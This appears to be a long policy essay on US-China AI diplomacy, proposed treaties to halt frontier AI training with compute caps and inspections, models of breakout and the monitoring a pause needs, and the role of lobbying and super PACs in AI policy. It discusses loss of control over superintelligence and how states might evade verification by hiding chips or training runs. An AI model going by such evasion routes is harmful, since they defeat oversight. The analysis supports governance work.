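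The reported agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the agreement might require a commander to confirm every strike, or only to approve the whole operation. An army could follow the second rule while leaving nearly all the killing to software.

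Trump went further at a press briefing, announcing that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI. He did not describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's account of the meeting mentions an "action plan" for stable relations (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), but such a plan might not include any limits on AI.

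The two governments set the separate dialogue between officials for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, but it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The AI channel has been slow to open so far, but not unusually so. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of a hotline in April 1963, and the line opened just under five months later. At that pace, the AI channel would open in February 2027. Chip controls have not stopped the talks, although the Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

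A binding limit on AI development would be harder to reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump's defeat in the midterm elections had reduced his ability to deliver what he promises. That matters most for anything that needs Congress, though he can set up a hotline without it.

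### Calls to slow down together

The demand for a slower pace comes partly from inside the industry. Employees called for coordinated slowing in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on pace, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment and that Musk posted his approval.

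Evaluators slow a company down only a little, so this is the easiest of Amodei's steps to promise. Coordination would slow the companies much more, and it needs every frontier company to take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Companies that agreed to slow down might also need the antitrust protection in section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

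Trump has refused to slow AI down. He has said that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his word for AI in general, and he calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. In Shenzhen he also said that people had to be careful with it. He can therefore promise joint guardrails and still refuse to slow AI down, as long as the guardrails limit how people use AI and not how fast companies develop it. On the day he announced them, he also urged communities to accept data centres.

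Some members of Congress want the opposite. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said these could not wait until 2027. But Congress can't negotiate with China. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is unlikely to propose a joint slowdown before the next president takes office in January 2029.

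### Whether rivals can agree during a race

Whether an agreement to stop the AI race is hopeless depends on how dangerous the leaders think the race is. Many people think it is hopeless because each side gains by continuing, no matter what the other does, so neither will stop and any promise to stop would be a lie. A simple calculation with invented values shows why the leaders' view of the danger matters.

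Suppose a government scores winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, a slower path that both sides share at 50, and a catastrophe for everyone at −1,000. If either side races, there is some chance of catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the two governments do | Score if the chance of catastrophe is 2% | Score if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
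| This one races, the rival holds back | 78 | −10 |
| Both race | 29 | −55 |
| This one holds back, the rival races | −20 | −100 |

At 2%, a government scores better by racing whatever its rival does, so the pessimists are right. At 10%, it does best by holding back if its rival holds back too, and it races only if it expects the rival to race. With these values, the incentives change at about 4.5%. Above that, neither side wants to cheat, but each needs to be sure that the other will hold back. Inspections would help, as would shared tests that convinced both governments the danger was real. This makes the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed before Shenzhen more important than it sounds.

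A leader who thinks AI is almost completely good belongs in the 2% column. Diplomats can do very little to change that view. A frightening accident might change it, as the Cuban missile crisis changed leaders' views of nuclear risk in 1962, but only if people survived the accident.

Rivals can reach agreements during a race, but they don't always keep them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up nearly all missile defences, which each had feared might give the other a decisive advantage. They could check on each other with spy satellites instead of inspectors, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Also in 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. AI research would be easier to hide than missile defences,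 so the germ-weapons case is the more worrying precedent.

Most of the successful agreements also left the main competition running. The test ban reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the nuclear arms race. Someone who fears a loss of control within two years needs an agreement that stops the most dangerous work, and governments have rarely agreed to that while they still hoped to win. Such an agreement is still possible, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

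### If no agreement comes

Rival states might restrain each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state saw a rival making an all-out bid for superintelligence, it would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert damage to a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Because every state could expect this, none would make the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the great powers are already more or less in this position. It recommends that governments make the situation safer by explaining what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

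Deterrence is attractive when time is short because it needs no negotiation. But a threat deters only if the rival can tell when someone has crossed the line. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence has never needed perfect information. That is fair, but nuclear missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model, and a company can keep its best models unreleased, as Anthropic did in 2026.

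Sabotage may also fail. Bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and a developer that expects an attack will spread out and hide its chips. Inspectors would then find it harder to check compliance with any later agreement. If each side is ready to attack the other's AI projects, an accident with runaway agents becomes much more dangerous, because it would look like the attack they were expecting. Governments that rely on deterrence therefore need the incident channel even more than governments that trust each other.

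Deterrence also does little about a developer that loses control of its own system before any rival notices. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the strategy, is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

The other alternative is for countries outside the two superpowers to act together, as Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. These countries would renounce superintelligence, watch for attempts to build it, restrict trade with countries that tried, and promise to protect one another. As more countries joined, the superpowers would lose more by staying out.

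A few middle powers have leverage because the Netherlands could stop exporting chipmaking machines and South Korea could stop exporting advanced memory. As with any chip ban, though, most of the effect would come a year or more later. These countries also depend on American troops and customers, and the United States could retaliate long before the shortage hurt it.

The Dutch government has shown little interest in such a fight. It recently issued a joint statement with China in favour of international rules on military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, insisted that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls on chipmaking machines, and he opposed an American bill that would tighten them. Since the government objects to cutting off China, it is unlikely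 to cut off both China and the United States. It could more easily join other middle powers in writing a common definition of an AI incident and a common set of tests, which Washington and Beijing could adopt without either having to accept the other's.

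## A binding limit on AI development and how to check it

A binding limit would stop some work on more capable models, which an incident channel or a shared set of tests would not. But neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a limit unless it can check that the other is complying. The main purpose of these checks, which diplomats call verification, is to prevent a breakout, a secret or sudden breach that gives one side a decisive lead before the other can respond.

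Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted such an agreement in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think the proposed halt might have to last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

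### What the draft agreement would forbid

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it and it uses only listed methods |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

These limits are very low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 100,000 H100 chips could exceed 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms will make models trained with the same compute more capable. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

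*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests adjusting a cap whenever a model matches earlier test results with less compute, so that the cap stays up to date as algorithms improve. Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

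To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster just under the size limit poses little danger. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would have 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit. This seems optimistic, since an appendix to the proposal allows two years to find the smallest ones.

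Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them.

The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Each government would need an agency to tell researchers what the rules cover and punish those who break them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers.

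The two governments would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days, and then ask the council for an inspection. The suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. Penalties would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

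This voting rule leaves a serious gap, because either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would itself be a warning, and each government could keep using its satellites and spies. But without the inspection, the other side would have to decide on weaker evidence whether to restart its own programme, or even attack.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, so they also describe a gradual route to it. The two governments would start with joint promises, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then open secure channels, send each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only after that. The incident channel is a first step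 on this route, but by early December 2026 the two governments had not announced any exchange of information about chips or training runs.

### What inspectors could detect

No single verification method is good enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, groups the main methods into checks on the chip, checks outside the chip, and checks that depend on people.

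| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who bought large numbers of chips | Smuggling and unrecorded resale | Sellers have records; governments would need a shared register |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Small sites, and what chips compute | Available now |
| Inspections | Hidden or missing chips at a known site | Sites that nobody suspects | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods; AI inspectors would need training |
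| Network limits, sensors and repeated computations | Large training runs at a declared site | Chips elsewhere, and harmful uses of a finished model | Simple limits could start soon; the rest needs trials |
| Security features on chips | Forbidden uses, without an inspector present | Chips without the features, or with broken ones | Two to five years from late 2025, plus time to install |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects, including research that needs few chips | Small projects with loyal staff | Spies are at work now; whistleblowers need legal protection |

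Sales records are a good place to start because so few companies make advanced chips, but they are incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

Satellites are best at finding large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts and gives off a lot of heat, so intelligence services could probably find it. They might or might not find one with 1,000 chips, and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. On optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26, the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. A site too small for satellites to find could therefore break the draft's rule quickly, but would take years to train a very large model unless algorithms improved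 a great deal.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to work out what they are being used for. The easiest approach is to make large-scale training impractical. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could replace the fast connections between chips with slow ones. The site could still serve users but not train a large model efficiently. This may become less effective as developers use more reinforcement learning, which consists partly of running the model.

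Where training is allowed, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The operator would declare each job and save the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, redo the computation on chips they trust and compare the results. If they redid 5% of the intervals, they would have a 64% chance of catching an operator who had falsified 20 intervals. They would also have to check that the declared jobs accounted for everything the chips did, perhaps by measuring power use and network traffic. Even when the operator has been honest, the results can differ slightly because chips may round differently, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how much difference to accept.

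Chips could eventually do some of the checking themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues list several ideas, including limits on the number of operations a chip can perform, licences that a chip needs to keep working, and restrictions on which other chips it can work with. They concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready to use, especially those that require hardware changes.

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected it to take another two to five years to develop chip features that a government could not secretly defeat. They based this on a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers and knew of no significant progress since. They thought adding the features to existing chips might take another one or two years. Even by the shortest estimates, the features would not be ready until late 2028, too late to stop a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Less secure versions might take only months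 to develop.

Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, or the owners would have to switch off the chips. Constant monitoring is feasible, at least for a limited number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

It is much harder to check how people are using a finished model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on preventing new training because it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic in October 2026 cast doubt on that assumption. If copies of a finished model can do AI research, inspectors would have to look at what the model is working on, which could include private messages or military secrets. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on running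 models would have to be more invasive. An agreement reached in 2027 would probably need such controls from the start.

Whistleblowers may be the best defence against research that needs few chips. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, though this does little for an engineer whose government won't let them leave.

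### Why the time to respond gets shorter

Detecting a violation helps only if it leaves enough time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models a three-year pause agreed by a leading country and a follower six months behind. It shows when both would rather keep the agreement than cheat.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes development while the leader remains paused. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's existing work. The closer it gets, the less it has left to learn from the leader, so in Gan's example it takes 12 months to catch up rather than six. The leader has those 12 months to discover the breach and restart.

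Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips and takes less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Cost of the monitoring needed, as a share of each country's gain from cooperating |
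|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 120% |

The last column depends on how much each outcome is worth to a country. Gan assigns each country 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the country that stays paused gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the follower's breach in time, it restarts development and both get 1.0, as in an open race. When the chance of discovery in time is p, the follower can expect 3.2 − 2.2p from cheating, which is no better than complying once p reaches about 32%.

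The chance of discovery depends on how closely the countries monitor each other and for how long. If monitoring would reveal a breach at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A shorter w therefore requires a higher m. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from cooperating. Cooperation is possible only if, for each country,

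ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / k

Here B is the value of an unanswered breakout, C the value of cooperation, R the value of a race, and k the cost of one unit of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most the country will pay for. Gan sets k at 27, which makes the condition 0.383/w ≤ 0.0556, so the leader needs at least 6.9 months to respond. In the example, the leader has at least that much time until month 18.9 of the pause.

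In Gan's model, if both countries also had to do the same safety research, and inspectors verified it, cooperation would hold until month 25.5 because it would be safer and therefore worth more. If monitoring instead cost half as much, without the matched safety research, cooperation would hold until at least month 31.8. The model stops applying then, because so little of the three-year pause would be left that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not cooperate at all.

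These figures do not predict how long a real agreement would last. Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and calls the values assigned to each country illustrative. The basic example assumes that there are no false alarms, that the leader can restart at once, and that if the leader cheated instead, the follower would always have 12 months to discover it and respond. It also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though the leader in the example would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting on schedule.

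Fairly small changes in the assumptions can move the dates a lot. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would hold only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries would never cooperate at the original monitoring cost. If governments use the much higher risks in the scenario on which Gan bases the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the follower win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable.

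If compute keeps growing, inspectors have to become faster even when neither side's models improve. This general point is more convincing than any of the dates. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the basic example.

Gan's standard for deterrence is also low for such a serious danger. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in the example. Someone who thinks a single breakout could kill everyone should want the extra monitoring anyway.

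But governments could slow the growth in compute. The draft agreement would let its Executive Council limit chip production, and in Gan's model the time to respond would not shrink if compute stopped growing. Such a limit would hurt chipmakers and their customers, but it might cost less than increasingly close monitoring.

### Whether the draft's safeguards are good enough

Hidden chips are the most obvious problem. Each government will probably assume that the other has some, and even 100,000 smuggled H100s, the low estimate, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. To train that fast, though, the owner would have to gather the chips at a site that satellites could find, or link many small sites efficiently. This is why the draft restricts research on training across small sites. Hidden chips are therefore less of a threat to a limit that lasts a year than to one that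 lasts decades.

Better algorithms are harder to control, because a few people with ordinary computers might discover them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of seven, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. They regard restrictions on research as regrettable but necessary, though American courts might reject them. US law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret by default since 1946, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional when private citizens work out the ideas independently. Interviews with 5,000 researchers would also do little to reveal research done by AI systems.

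Inspections could expose secrets. Inspectors would see training code and data, and a spy among them might learn how to build a better AI model. The draft would require sites to log inspectors' access and forbid them to take data away. It would also allow fewer foreign visits to military and intelligence sites and rely more on automatic checks there. That may be necessary to get governments to sign, but those sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a breakout. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten a country's security. The model leaves out this security risk, so a real agreement could be harder to reach than the example suggests.

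The enforcement powers could be abused. A member could attack a data centre on evidence that only it had judged credible. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against itself. At home, an agency that tracks researchers and their jobs could easily be used to silence critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was gone. They also argue that a race could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would be a much greater concentration of power.

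That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under surveillance for years with little benefit. Governments could also leave out the clause on attacks, as similar agreements often do. Countries might still threaten force, but they would not have promised in advance to tolerate it.

The draft has no agreed condition for ending the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest a record of solving safety problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work, but leave the details open to debate. A government that is behind in AI might keep objecting to ending the limit, and one that is ahead might declare the safety problems solved too soon. Either could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. A great power that had decided to race seems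 unlikely to obey that rule.

A shorter pause that both sides could renew would avoid some of these problems. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 12-month pause would only just catch up by the end. A renewal at that point could last only 8.6 months before a cheating follower caught up, because both countries would have more chips. Short terms would force leaders to keep reviewing the evidence, but each deadline would give companies a reason to prepare for a race.

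### What governments could build without an agreement

Much of this work doesn't need another country's consent. A government can require owners to register large clusters, compare the register with sales records and electricity use, and investigate the differences. It can also protect whistleblowers by law and train inspectors. Scher and colleagues recommend paying for trials that use satellite images and public information to find data centres. They also want governments to avoid building secret data centres, which would make a later agreement much harder to verify.

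Research on secure chips should start early because it takes longest, and signing an agreement could not speed it up much. Even without an agreement, governments could use these chips to help prevent smuggling and enforce limits at home. But an official or a hacker could also use a remote shutdown feature to disable a hospital's computers. Engineers could start with features that only report a chip's use, and leave out remote shutdown until outside experts have tried to break the system.

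American and Chinese engineers could also test the checks together before their governments agree on any limit. They could use a small cluster in a third country and a model whose weights are already public, so that neither side risked losing an advanced model. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run, and the other would try to find it with power meters, network records and repeated computations. The test would measure how much monitoring costs and how often it works, both of which Gan had to assume.

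## What private money can do

A wealthy donor could pay for a joint test of verification methods immediately, but can't make a developer obey a rule. Donors who want a rule enforced have to persuade officials or the voters who elect them. Wealthy Americans have many legal ways to try, several of them with no spending limit. These options differ most in how long they take.

| Channel | Main legal limit | Time to first effect | Usual failure |
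|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to officials in person | Bribery is a crime | Days or weeks | A polite hearing and no action |
| Hired lobbyists | Registration and quarterly reports | Weeks for a meeting, often years for a law | Opponents only have to block the bill |
| Grants to charities | No election work, little lobbying | Months | Good reports that nobody uses |
| Grants to advocacy groups | Elections can't be their main activity | Weeks, if the group exists | The group can't hire fast enough |
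| Independent election spending | No coordination with candidates | Up to two years | The candidate loses, or wins and ignores the donor |
| Ballot measures | Only some states and towns allow them | Months to two years | No effect on federal law |
| Litigation | The plaintiff must show a concrete injury | Weeks for an injunction, years for a final ruling | Dismissal before the judge considers the main question |
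| Public campaigns | Few | Weeks for attention, years for a law | Attention fades |
| Model bills, expert staff, research | Ethics rules on outside help for officials | Months | No official takes up the work |

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers only people who lobby for pay, so a donor who telephones a senator is not legally a lobbyist. The Act doesn't limit how much a client may spend on lobbyists. Donors could give each candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26. Companies can't give their own money to federal candidates, but they can set up political action committees (PACs) that pass on their employees' contributions. Nvidia started one in August 2026, and its employees may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*.

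How soon a ballot measure can reach voters depends on where it is filed. California votes on citizens' initiatives only at general elections in even-numbered years, so the next chance there is November 2028. Maine, Ohio and Washington can vote in 2027, and local measures can be quicker, as the data-centre votes showed.

Lawsuits work fast when a law already covers the problem. Anthropic, for example, got an injunction against the Pentagon within weeks. But a citizen who fears a future catastrophe would struggle to show the concrete injury needed to sue, and only California's attorney general can enforce the state's SB 53.

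### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

Tax law divides most of the relevant non-profits into two kinds. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it can't support or oppose a candidate, and it can do only limited lobbying. Most charities can choose a formula under which the annual lobbying limit starts at 20% of the first $500,000 they spend and rises to a maximum of $1 million once they spend $17 million.

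A 501(c)(4) organisation, the usual form for an advocacy group, can lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it usually doesn't have to name them publicly. Many campaigns run both a 501(c)(4) and a 501(c)(3) charity.

Wealthy families often keep their charitable money in a private foundation, which is a 501(c)(3) with stricter rules. A foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a 20% tax on that money, and another 100% if it fails to correct the mistake, for example by recovering what it can. On $12 million of lobbying, the first tax would be $2.4 million and the second $12 million. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can also owe tax. Because of these taxes, foundations act as if lobbying were banned.

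The ban on lobbying covers only attempts to influence legislation. A foundation may pay people to press the Commerce Department for a tougher export rule, since a regulation isn't legislation. It may also publish a balanced analysis of a bill, answer a committee's written request for technical advice, and give general support to a charity that does some lobbying. But a treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation from the time American negotiators start discussing it with other governments, so a foundation that supports work on an AI agreement could break the ban without realizing it.

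Super PACs can raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions to spend on elections, but they must disclose their donors and can't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, has a main super PAC, an affiliate for each party, and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements on issues without disclosing donors (HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

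Federal law bars foreigners, except lawful permanent residents, from giving or spending money in any federal, state or local election in the United States, directly or through someone else. A British billionaire without a green card could pay for research on chip security in California but couldn't give money to a super PAC. The Federal Election Commission has treated ballot measures as outside the ban, though some states ban foreign money in those too.

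### Access and changed policy

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran the best-known test of whether donors get more access. In 2013 a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All the members had given to political campaigns, but Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices would learn this. The group told 64 offices that the visitors would be local campaign donors and told the other 127 that they would be local constituents.

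Offices that were told about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the other offices. With slightly less senior staff included, such as legislative directors, the figures are 18.8% and 5.5%. Because the offices told about the donations were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that donating improves access to senior officials. But the first comparison is based on 8 meetings in one group and 3 in the other, and the experiment did not measure whether any meeting changed a vote.

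Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues looked at outcomes in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew a random sample of lobbyists, weighted towards the busiest, from disclosure reports and asked each what they had been working on. This gave them 98 issues, including many dull ones that a study of famous issues would have missed. They interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

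On about 60% of the issues, policy did not change within two years. When it did change, it usually changed substantially. Money was only weakly related to who won, partly because rich organisations were often on both sides of an issue. Current policy also already reflects the influence of whoever won earlier fights, so the wealthy have less need to change it.

The study can't show what would have happened if one side had spent more, and it may miss how money affects which issues Congress considers. Still, a donor with short timelines should expect to get meetings easily but to have less than an even chance of changing policy within one Congress.

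### Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill, which passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House version did not include it. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Trump and leading members of Congress, and the negotiators kept the measure out of the final text (The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*).

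CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and the number of its lobbyists from 4 to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes Nvidia's top lawyer, spent another $1.8 million in 2025. A former employee of the association told CBS that Nvidia overruled even statements that only recognised officials' national security concerns.

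Eastland reports that Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million against his bill. That is roughly everything Nvidia spent on federal lobbying that year, so it probably spent less on this bill. The yearly total is also uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts it at $6 million and explains that companies can report lobbying under different accounting methods.

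Nvidia's opponents may have had more money and still lost. Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, as did the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Amazon alone spent more than $17 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026), though that total covered many subjects.

Nvidia had two advantages that did not depend on its spending. It only had to keep a measure out of a bill, and the White House agreed with it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had been urging Republican senators to drop the measure since September (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). Lobbying may have strengthened the administration's resolve, but nobody can say by how much.

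The victory lasted a year, until congressional leaders agreed to attach tougher chip bills to the next defence bill. But that year was valuable to Nvidia, whose H200 sales to China reached $2.4 billion in a single quarter of 2026, nearly 500 times the $5 million. Unlike Nvidia, a donor who wants a new safety law has to persuade every chamber, committee and president that could block it.

### The AI super PACs of 2026

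Two networks of super PACs spent money on AI policy in the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
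| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two results still to come | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates had safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Anthropic has also given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it goes to elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total of $79 million from an independent tracker that covers only House and Senate seats.

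Their biggest contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Sledge's count for this race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries.

Neither side seems to have gained much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry replaced one critic with another. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, also left. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

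A candidate backed by a donor may win and then not do what the donor hoped, or may lose. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

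Public First can point to two new members of the House, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI bills in Colorado and California. They have experience that few members share, but only two of the House's 435 votes. Leading the Future may still be able to use its access to block or weaken bills. Its spokesman says AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate to pass. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than the network's money.

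### The campaign to freeze AI

Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of climate campaigns. It wants to slow the development of dangerous systems and give the public a say in how companies use AI and a share of the economic gains. By autumn its slogan was "Freeze AI Now". Its partners for a national walkout on 20 October included National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March (Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*).

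It organised the walkout quickly, in under eight weeks. Organisers expected action at more than 50 places, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, although the group had earlier aimed for more than 100 colleges. Students at Florida A&M were mainly worried about AI surveillance. A broad coalition is easier to build when people can bring their own grievances, but Congress could address many of those grievances without slowing any training runs.

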